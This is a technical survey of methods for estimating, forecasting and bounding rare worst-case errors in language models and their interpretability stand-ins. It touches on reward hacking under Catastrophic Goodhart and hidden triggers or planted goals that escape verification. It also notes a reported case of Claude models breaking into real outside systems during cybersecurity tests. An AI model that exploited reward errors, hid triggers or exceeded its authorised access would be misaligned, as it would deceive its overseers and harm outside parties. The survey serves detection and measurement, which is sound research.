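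Suppose failures normally occur on one input in a million, and the new distribution makes every failing input 10,000 times more likely. A sample of 1,000 inputs then includes about ten failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, which matches the true rate of one in a million.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two versions of importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. Both versions use gradients to find input tokens that favour the target token. One changes the probability of each input token separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs and so can find combinations of tokens that favour the target.

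They compared these with a method that needs no failing input. It records the final activations on n inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

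Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. They ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method had only about 65,000 runs, with which ordinary sampling would find almost nothing. On the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5, the recombination method by about 9, and a single estimate used for every token by about 14.

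These scores overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would normally be unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

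Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. It begins with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies around at random without letting them fall back. Repeating this until the target token comes out on top gives

P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2 from level 1) × … × P(fail from the last level).

Nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, would give a probability of one in a billion. These estimates were less biased than the recombination method's, but they varied more from token to token. The recombination method did better on a score that penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, because it erred towards overestimating. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not safety guarantees. Their method explores activations instead of text, and some of the activations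 it finds may not correspond to any possible input.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full answers to estimate how often a model's random sampling produces a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They created a less safe version of the model by adding to its activations a vector that discourages refusal, and tuned this version to stay close to the original. They then drew answers from it and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one.

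Across 313 harmful requests and five models, estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The team reports a 10- to 20-fold saving but shows the size of the error only as curves. The comparison also left out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so the method's accuracy is least certain for the rarest failures, where it is most needed.

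### When the sample lacks a kind of failure

A curve fitted to common failures cannot predict a rare failure with a different cause. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the error of the Jones forecast into three parts. The first is noise, because the few highest scores vary from sample to sample. The second arises when the true tail departs from the fitted line, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The third arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the sample lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

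One test was designed so that a small sample would usually miss a rare type of prompt that appears in deployment. A language model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks optimised to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of including at least one. If the sample includes no attacks, a forecaster can predict their success only if it is related to how the model responds to the other prompts.

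The problem also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages that a dataset had marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

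To make the forecasts more accurate, they change the model itself. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small sample and a large "deployment" set, make the forecast, and adjust the model's weights to reduce its error. In the password test, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any upward adjustment to a score. A gentler version, which changes the model much less, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on passwords and 3.2 on the toxic messages.

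A forecast can fail even with a large sample if the inputs change. Wang used mistakes on easy questions to predict the number of severe mistakes on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The slope of the tail was nearly the same on both sets of questions, but the models made more mistakes at every level of severity on the hard questions, and a fit to the easy questions could not predict that increase.

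Small changes in wording can have large effects too. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite.

The team then used 30% of these rewrites to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But the description suggests that they split the rewrites at random. With 25 versions of each request, a random split would put almost every request in both groups, so the test mainly covered new wordings of requests already in the 30% sample.

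Checking that the test inputs resemble the deployment inputs overall doesn't solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still differ by any amount in their far quantiles. (The KL divergence here compares two distributions of scores, not a stand-in's predictions with the full model's.) Suppose every error is 0.01 nats in testing, and deployment is the same except that one input in 10,000 has an error of 20 nats. The KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the test distribution is −ln(0.9999), or about 0.0001, but the error at the 1-in-20,000 quantile rises from 0.01 to 20 nats. If the failures were ten times rarer and five times larger, the divergence would fall to about 0.00001, while the gap further out in the tail would grow to about 100 nats.

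The result also holds for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, this distance falls from 0.002 to 0.001 nats as the gap grows.

### Using these methods on faithfulness errors

Of these methods, only the percentile theorem comes from a study of faithfulness. Researchers tested the others on model behaviors, such as leaking a password or answering a harmful request, rather than on the error e(x) between a model and its stand-in. The 3/n rule and the percentile theorem apply to e(x) unchanged because they hold for any number measured on independent inputs.

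The Jones forecast should be easier to apply to e(x) in one respect, because one run of each model gives the KL divergence between their predictions, while measuring the chance of a harmful answer can take hundreds of samples per query. It is harder to choose a scale on which the tail is straight, because each tenfold increase in rarity adds a fixed amount to the error if the tail is exponential but multiplies the error by a fixed factor if the tail is Pareto.

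The percentiles and largest errors in earlier sections allow a rough check. For the circuits, each forecast extends a line through the 99th and 99.9th percentiles to one pair in a million. For Liu's compressed model, it extends a line through the 95th and 99th percentiles to one token in 331,000.

| Errors in nats | Forecast, exponential tail | Forecast, Pareto tail | Largest measured |
|---|---|---|---|
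| IOI circuit, matched pairs | 7.9 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Docstring circuit, matched pairs | 10.5 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Greater-than circuit, matched pairs | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Compressed Qwen model | 2.0 | 305 | 26.4 |

The exponential forecast is fairly good for the IOI and docstring circuits, but for the compressed model it is too low by a factor of 13, and the Pareto forecast is too high by a factor of 12. This check is also easier than forecasting from a small sample, because the percentiles come from the same large samples as the maximum, and a forecast from 1,000 inputs would be noisier. Before relying on either forecast, a researcher could fit it to a small part of a large test set and see how well it predicts the rest.

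Importance sampling needs an input distribution with known probabilities. Ordinary web text doesn't have one, but the circuit tasks do, because their prompts come from templates filled from fixed lists. A researcher could raise the share of prompts containing one of the two romantic objects, which the IOI circuit handles poorly, from the usual 25% to 75%, then weight those prompts by 1/3 and the others by 3. To look for unknown failures, a researcher could choose input tokens using the gradient of e(x), as Wu and Hilton did with the target token's score, but this requires computing gradients through both the full model and the stand-in.

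The recombination and staged methods would need more changes, because they work with the final activations of one model, while e(x) depends on the predictions of two. They would have to sample both models' activations together, since sampling them independently would destroy the agreement that e(x) is supposed to measure.

Training for predictable failures would make more sense on the stand-in than on the full model, because retraining the full model would change what the stand-in is meant to explain. One could, for example, add the forecast error to a transcoder's training objective. The same safeguard would be necessary, since a transcoder could also make its worst errors easier to forecast by making its ordinary errors larger.

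## Can the worst case be found or bounded?

A random sample can bound how often large errors occur, but not how large the largest one is. To study the largest error directly, researchers can search for inputs or ablations that produce large errors, usually with an optimiser that follows the gradient of the error. Or they can prove that the error stays below some limit for every input or ablation in a stated set.

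These methods bound the worst case from opposite sides. A search that finds an error of 9 nats proves that the worst case is at least 9. If it finds nothing larger, that proves nothing, because a better search might. A proof that the error never exceeds 50 nats covers inputs nobody has tried, but the true maximum may be far below 50, because proofs rely on simplifications that overstate the error. In general,

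largest error found ≤ true worst case ≤ limit proved.

The worst-case error could be anywhere between the outer two numbers, here 9 and 50. For the IOI circuit, the largest error in a million sampled pairs gives only the lower bound.

### Two kinds of worst case

A circuit's error e(x, a) depends on the input x and the ablation a. The worst case over inputs is the largest e(x, a) for one fixed ablation. The worst case over ablations is usually the largest average of e(x, a) over a fixed set of inputs as a varies.

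Suppose a circuit has errors of 1 and 1 on two inputs under ablation A, and errors of 0 and 8 under ablation B. With ablation A fixed, the worst error over inputs is 1. If errors are averaged over inputs, the worst ablation is B, with an average of 4. The worst error over both inputs and ablations is 8, which neither of the other figures shows.

Wang and colleagues removed heads from the IOI circuit and compared averages over prompts, so they searched over ablations rather than inputs. A transcoder or sparse autoencoder replaces a layer completely, so only the worst case over inputs applies to it.

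### Searching for the most harmful ablation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and colleagues at the company Goodfire, introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, which includes a more powerful search over ablations. The method splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple subcomponents, plus a leftover term that makes the sum exact. Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at every position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

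If these estimates are right, weakening or removing unimportant subcomponents should not change the output. To test this, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r,

where g is the subcomponent's importance and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength at all in the range.

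The values of r can be random, or an optimiser can choose them to maximise the mean KL divergence from the full model. The optimiser repeatedly adjusts r in the direction that most increases this divergence, and resets any value that leaves the allowed range to the nearest endpoint. Training penalises the errors from both random and optimised masks. It also penalises high importance values, because otherwise the method could label everything important and the masks would test nothing.

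The team applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, of which an average of 205 had any importance at a given position, so the optimiser was free to alter thousands of others. Random masks raised the model's loss by only 0.13 nats, from 2.71 to 2.84. The optimiser did far more damage:

| Optimisation steps | Mean KL divergence from the full model (nats) |
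|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A stand-in that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln(50,277), or 10.8 nats. At 40.2 nats, the masked model is much worse than this uniform guess. The error was still rising when the search ended, so 40.2 nats is a lower bound on the worst case.

Each figure is also an average over 128 sequences of 512 tokens, because the optimiser had to use one set of r values for the whole batch. The search is for the worst ablation, and it gives little information about the worst input. Some tokens must have errors above 40.2 nats, but the average doesn't show how far above.

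### Should an explanation survive every ablation?

Bushnaq's team would like the decomposition to be more robust than this, but argues that complete robustness would be too strict a demand.

There is a strong case for requiring some robustness. Without it, a decomposition could have one component for every training input, each built to reproduce the right output on that input and marked as unimportant everywhere else. It would match the full model perfectly on the training data and explain nothing, like a transcoder that memorises. Requiring the output to stay the same when other components are partly or fully active rules this out, because the memorised pieces would interfere with one another. This requirement also lets researchers combine the components they found on two inputs and expect the combination to work on both.

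The case against requiring complete robustness is that it can reject reasonable explanations. Networks can pack more circuits into a layer than it has neurons, and the circuits not in use on a given input still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, in equal numbers, so they sum to zero. Setting each circuit's strength at random between 0 and 1 typically changes the logit by about 0.3, but an optimiser that removes only the 5,000 negative circuits changes it by 50. The explanation that these circuits are unimportant would then fail the test badly, even though it is reasonable.

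Someone editing a model is unlikely to accidentally choose a mask tuned to the noise on one input. If researchers remove the components for biology to make a model forget the subject, the removed set won't be exactly the one that disrupts a sentence about football. The team therefore wants to penalise masks that do damage on many inputs, not just one, so it makes the optimiser use the same r values for a whole batch.

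This argument shows that the largest possible error is the wrong target, but the 40.2 nats are still a concern. The optimiser reached that figure with the restriction in place, so by the team's reasoning at least some of the damage should reflect systematic faults. The optimiser had tens of thousands of values to set, however, so it may also have fitted noise that the 128 sequences happened to share. Applying the same r values to new sequences would help separate the two, because the error would fall sharply if most of the damage came from noise.

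The test may also be too strict because the optimiser can remove subcomponents separately. When several belong to one mechanism, only removing them together is a fair test.

The team suggests judging robustness by the ablations that people will realistically perform. That standard is sensible for ablations chosen by hand, but less reassuring when software chooses them. Many automated circuit searches also use gradients to select what to remove, so they could find a harmful combination that a person would never pick.

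### Verifying a circuit together with its model

Ruling out large errors requires a proof. Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a continuous region. The region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Testing can't cover such a region because it contains infinitely many images.

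In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to check circuits. They join a copy of each circuit to the full model so that both receive the same input, then run the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

Joining the two networks lets the verifier use what they have in common. Suppose the model computes 2x and the circuit computes 1.9x, for x between 0 and 1. Bounding each output separately puts the model's between 0 and 2 and the circuit's between 0 and 1.9, which proves only that they differ by at most 2. A verifier that tracks both as functions of the same x can prove that the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1.

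The researchers find circuits by starting with the whole network and removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit passes a check. They compared a version that checks sampled images with one that calls the verifier at every step, producing 100 circuits with each version on four sets of images. The networks were small vision models, and the components were neurons or filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the image.

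| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All of the verified circuits were robust, meaning that they stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The method guarantees this by rejecting any removal that the verifier can't approve. It is more informative that so few of the sampled circuits were robust, and that robustness required only one to three extra components on average. The main drawback was running time, which rose by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 18,000.

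The low percentages don't show that the sampled circuits fail badly. The search keeps removing components until the next removal would exceed the tolerance δ, so the final circuit may be close to δ even on the sampled images, and a slight change to an image could push it over. The score counts a circuit that exceeds δ by 1% the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold.

That test covers the worst case over inputs, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. A second test covers the worst case over ablations. It keeps the images fixed and lets the components outside the circuit take any values they would have on some input in a continuous region. Among circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation, 33.3% to 63.3% passed, depending on the images and the ablation. The verified circuits all passed and were about the same size.

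Combining the two guarantees also prevents a problem described earlier, where one of Wu's circuits matched GPT-2 much less well after the team added connections. Testing with a single fixed ablation doesn't prevent this. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, two components cancel each other, so adding only one of them to a correct circuit breaks it, but adding both does not. They prove that adding components can't break a circuit that matches the model on every input in a region and under every ablation drawn from that region or a larger one, provided the allowed ablations include all combinations of the components' values. Roughly, adding a component then only replaces one allowed value with another, which the guarantee already covers.

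### Worst-case steps in a proof about the average

The guarantees for verified circuits cover small regions around chosen images. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They use an explanation of how the model works to shorten the proof.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 copies of a one-layer transformer trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy. The average accuracy was 99.92%. Running every input proves a model's accuracy, but the proof is very long, and this method becomes impossible for larger models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens has about 10²⁴⁰⁷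 possible inputs of 512 tokens.

These models have a simple explanation. An attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to most. A few other terms, such as the effect of a number's position, are small and seem unimportant.

An ordinary ablation would set these small terms to zero or to their average. Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts whichever values hurt the model most. If the model would still answer correctly, its real answer must be correct too. If not, the proof counts the input as an error, even though the model may answer it correctly. Averaging over inputs gives

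true accuracy ≥ share of inputs that are correct whatever the unexplained parts do.

The proof therefore considers the worst case for each input or group of inputs, but the theorem is about average performance.

Researchers can shorten the proof by covering more inputs at once, but this gives a more pessimistic bound. One version checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because a property of attention means that correct answers on these sequences imply correct answers on the others. A shorter version also uses the finding that the head mostly ignores small numbers, and treats all sufficiently small numbers as if they were the most harmful one.

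| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify one small term, with a careful error bound | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same simplification, with a cruder error bound | 0.0003% | 2 million |

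The second proof uses about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It leaves 4.69% of inputs, or about 787,000 sequences, unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. A proof would have to certify 99.9999% of inputs to show that errors affect at most one in a million.

A weak bound may reflect a weak proof rather than a bad explanation. The proofs in the last two rows simplify the same term and differ only in how they bound the resulting error, yet one proves 63.3% and the other proves almost nothing. When the researchers held the type of proof fixed, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention more closely followed the simple pattern in the explanation. Bounds can therefore help to compare explanations, but only if the proofs are equally good.

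That would be useful because researchers sometimes reach incompatible explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same kind of network, and consider compact proofs a promising way to judge between explanations. A later study of networks trained on group operations, which generalise arithmetic, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

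### From toy models to language models

So far, people have had to write each compact proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to produce one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct activations in many layers. The proof takes the error in the first layer and gives the largest error it could cause in each later layer.

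The proof keeps the calculation short by treating each MLP neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counting the other features' effects as error. In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input on average, so this error was large. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to prove anything about the whole model.

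In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (September 2026) give limits on the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders in real language models, mainly GPT-2. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, record the activations at each layer, and enclose these activations in a continuous region. A search within the region finds a large reconstruction error, and a verifier proves an upper limit on the error everywhere in the region. They measure error as the largest mismatch in any single dimension of the activation.

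For GPT-2's second layer (layer 1 in the usual numbering from zero), the sparse autoencoder's error provably stays below 1 on a typical sentence. The synonyms changed GPT-2's own activations by about the same amount, so this limit is no smaller than the differences the autoencoder is supposed to represent. In later layers, both the errors found by search and the proved limits were higher, so the increase isn't just a weakness of the verifier. The gap between the errors found and the proved limits was generally wider for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders.

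The region also contains activations between the recorded ones, which may not correspond to any sentence. If the search finds an error there, that error is a lower bound on the worst case in the region, but the worst case for real sentences could be smaller. The proved limit still holds for every sentence whose activations lie in the region.

The same caution applies to the paper's example of a sentence asking how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. In a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, four of the sentence's eight strongest features concern biology. The researchers took one harmless substitution, "somebody" for "someone", and searched the surrounding region for activations that suppressed those four features. They found activations that removed all four from the top eight. This shows that a small change in activations can remove a warning sign, but not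 that the substitution alone would do it.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer to lower the proved limit. The limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the top 20 throughout the region. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of sentences after a single synonym replacement. An autoencoder that always showed the same features would be perfectly stable but useless, so stable features are valuable only if the reconstruction error is also small.

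### What stops the proofs from scaling

Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Practical verifiers instead enclose the possible values at each layer in a shape that is easier to calculate with, such as a box. The shape also includes values that can't occur, and this excess grows with each layer.

The crosscoder proof shows how fast this can happen. If a layer can multiply an incoming error by at most K and add a new error of at most ε, the limit after L layers is

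ε × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)).

With K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 41 after 12 layers and 43 million after 32. Real errors usually grow much less, because they partly cancel or point in directions that don't affect later layers. But a proof can use this only if someone can show why it happens. Gross and colleagues had the same problem in a one-layer model, where simplifying four matrices separately gave an error limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such noise doesn't build up. If so, understanding the important mechanisms better would not be enough, since the noise would still make the proven limit too loose to be useful.

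Ladner and Althoff avoid this build-up by drawing a new region at every layer from recorded activations, so they have separate guarantees for individual layers but none for the whole network. To connect these guarantees, they would have to show that everything leaving one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. For the sparse autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6, the region they used was about five times too small. They propose more computing time, larger regions and retraining parts of the language model to make it more stable. Retraining might work for a developer who is still building a model, but the guarantee would apply only to the retrained version.

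Size alone is a less serious obstacle for single layers. Checking one sentence at one layer took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, and the method also worked on replacements for layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Verification tools also continue to improve. A yearly competition compares their speed and scalability, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the most recent one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). But *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) describes both verified circuits and compact proofs as confined to small models.

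Some papers offer guarantees that are easier to scale but don't limit the worst-case error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proves that a circuit search will keep finding the same components after limited changes to its dataset. This addresses the instability Méloux and colleagues measured, but a stable circuit can still have large errors. Gross's team suggests replacing worst-case assumptions about noise with estimates of its typical effect. This could give useful numbers for larger models, but they would no longer be guaranteed bounds.

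Even a complete proof for a language model would apply only to the inputs in its stated region. If Ladner and Althoff connected all of GPT-2's layers, the result would cover one sentence and its variants with synonyms. A model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour could pass that check for millions of ordinary sentences, because the trigger phrase would lie outside every verified region.

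## Which summary statistic suits which safety claim?

Searching for the worst case or proving a limit on it takes far more work than computing an average, and many claims need neither. Which statistic is enough depends on what someone wants to conclude and on who chooses the inputs. Here are six common claims, each with a statistic that can support it:

| Claim | Statistic | What to state with it |
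|---|---|---|
| One method matches the full model better than another on typical inputs | Mean or median error, with an interval for the difference | The test inputs and the ablation |
| An explanation accounts for the output on one prompt | The error on that prompt | How much of the match comes from correction terms |
| Errors will do little harm on a fixed distribution of inputs | Harm-weighted mean | The cost given to each kind of error |
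| The stand-in fails on less than a share r of inputs | Exceedance probability, with an upper confidence bound | The failure threshold and the number of independent inputs |
| Rare failures are mild | Tail mean | The worst fraction it covers |
| The model lacks some mechanism, or the stand-in is reliable on inputs that someone selects | Worst-case bound, or the largest error found by a search | The set of inputs covered, or the effort spent |

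### Typical inputs and single prompts

A researcher choosing between two transcoders for everyday work can compare their mean errors if large errors matter in proportion to their size, or their median errors if only ordinary inputs matter. The researcher should run both transcoders on the same inputs and compute a confidence interval for the difference in error, since a hard input tends to raise both errors.

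Suppose the mean errors are 0.50 and 0.48 nats, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.05. The data don't establish that either transcoder is better, or that the two are equally good. In the toxicity study described earlier, Zhou used a stricter test for equality. One first chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, then claims equality only if the whole interval lies within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03 nats, the two transcoders would fail this test because the interval extends to 0.05.

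Zhou compared six pairs of language models this way. Three pairs had equivalent mean toxicity, but only one of those also had equivalent tail means over the worst 10% of outputs. In the other two, the tail means were close, but the intervals were too wide to establish equivalence, even though Zhou allowed twice the tolerance used for the mean. It takes more data to show that two methods have equally mild tails than to show that they have equal averages.

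If the claim concerns one prompt, the errors on other prompts are irrelevant. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku left almost everything unexplained on the scrambled malware request, and no average over ordinary text would have shown this. When correction terms force the output error on a prompt to zero, the share of influence that passes through those terms is more informative than that error. But using the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a reworded prompt involves a claim about a set of inputs, which requires evidence from more than one input.

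### Harm, frequency and severity

KL divergence is a poor measure of harm. An error of 20 nats on a comma may do no damage, while an error of 1 nat on the dose of a drug could be serious. If h(x) is the cost of relying on the stand-in for input x, then

expected harm = average of h(x).

Suppose one probe fails on 1% of inputs and each failure does 1 unit of harm, while another fails on 0.01% of inputs and each failure does 1,000 units. The second probe fails a hundred times less often but does ten times as much harm, averaging 0.1 units per input compared with 0.01. The weighted test error in the Gemini probe study was a simple form of this calculation.

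A harm-weighted mean requires someone to assign a harm value to every kind of failure. If people can't agree on those values, they can set a maximum failure rate r instead and check whether an upper confidence bound on the exceedance probability is below r. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% bound is about 3/n.

A bound of this kind depends on how well failures are detected. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where a Claude model had broken into real outside systems. The scan found three. If the transcripts were independent and the scan had missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate in similar tests would be about one in 18,000. But the scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some, including one in which Anthropic later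 found a fourth incident. If a scan catches only half of the incidents, the true bound is twice as high.

Unlike a failure rate or a percentile, the tail mean (the average error over a stated worst fraction of outputs) measures how bad the failures are. It also estimates a fixed quantity as long as the true mean is finite, whereas the largest error in a sample tends to grow with sample size. The tail mean is easier to estimate than the shape of the tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found a difference of 0.28 in the fitted shape parameter between two versions of one model, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 outputs above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

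### When someone selects the inputs

All of these statistics except the error on a single prompt assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs. Selection breaks this assumption even if every candidate comes from the original distribution. Suppose a share p of inputs makes the stand-in fail, and someone draws n inputs and keeps the one that looks best according to the stand-in. If failing inputs always look best, then

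P(the chosen input fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p.

For the earlier stand-in, with an error of 20 nats on one input in 10,000 and 0.01 on the rest, this gives:

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen input fails | Average error on the chosen input (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 20 |

A failure rate is still useful when the selection is weak and its strength is known. If one input in a million fails and the selection is among 1,000 randomly drawn candidates, the chance of selecting a failure is at most 0.1%. But an attacker who follows gradients can reach inputs that random sampling would take billions of draws to find, so that search can't be treated as a selection among any realistic number of random draws.

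Limiting how far the inputs can drift gives surprisingly little protection. If the KL divergence of the new input distribution from the old one is at most d nats, the new failure rate q must satisfy

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ d.

With a limit of 1 nat, a failure rate of one in 10,000 could rise to about 16% after the shift, and a rate of one in a billion could still rise to about 6%. Making failures 100,000 times rarer therefore reduces the worst possible rate after the shift by less than a factor of three.

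A claim that a model lacks some mechanism, such as a hidden trigger, covers all inputs, so a single counterexample refutes it. If no proof is available, the next best evidence is a search that found nothing, reported with how extensive the search was. When Bushnaq's team searched for harmful ablations, the error kept rising as the optimiser took more steps, so a search result means little without the number of steps. Searchers can also test themselves on planted cases. Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. The share of planted goals that a team finds roughly indicates how strongly its failure to find a real one suggests that none exists.

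### What heavy-tailed errors do under optimisation

The best-developed theory of errors under selection concerns reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train a language model to earn high rewards. They usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original language model, hoping that a model that stays close to the original won't exploit mistakes in the reward.

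Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope can fail. (Garriga-Alonso also co-wrote the study of a million prompt pairs.) They write the measured reward U as the true value V plus an error X. A language model can earn a high average reward by behaving like the original almost always and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous X. Take a threshold t and raise the probability that X exceeds t to c/t. The average error then rises by about c or more, however large t is, and the KL cost is at most about

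(c/t) × ln(1 / P(X > t)),

where P is the probability under the original model. If X is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the cost falls towards zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the error X has a Pareto tail, with P(X > t) = 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 originally occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their frequency to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If X were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, adding 15 would require a divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

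All of this extra reward comes from X, so none of it is real. If V is light-tailed, its average cannot rise noticeably when the KL divergence is close to zero.

The proof assumes that X has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the original model, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not assume that X and V are independent. But it proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing during training.

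They also prove a more hopeful result. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. This result depends on independence. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution, while X has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. X is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Yet nearly all the outputs with the highest U have a V of 1 or less, because only mediocre outputs have errors that can raise U that far.

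The two reward models that Kwa's team tested looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. A gradient-based search found an input with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a better one might do more damage. Light tails also haven't prevented optimisation from causing harm in practice. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that strong optimisation against small reward models lowered true quality. Kwa's team attributes this to dependence between the errors and the true value.

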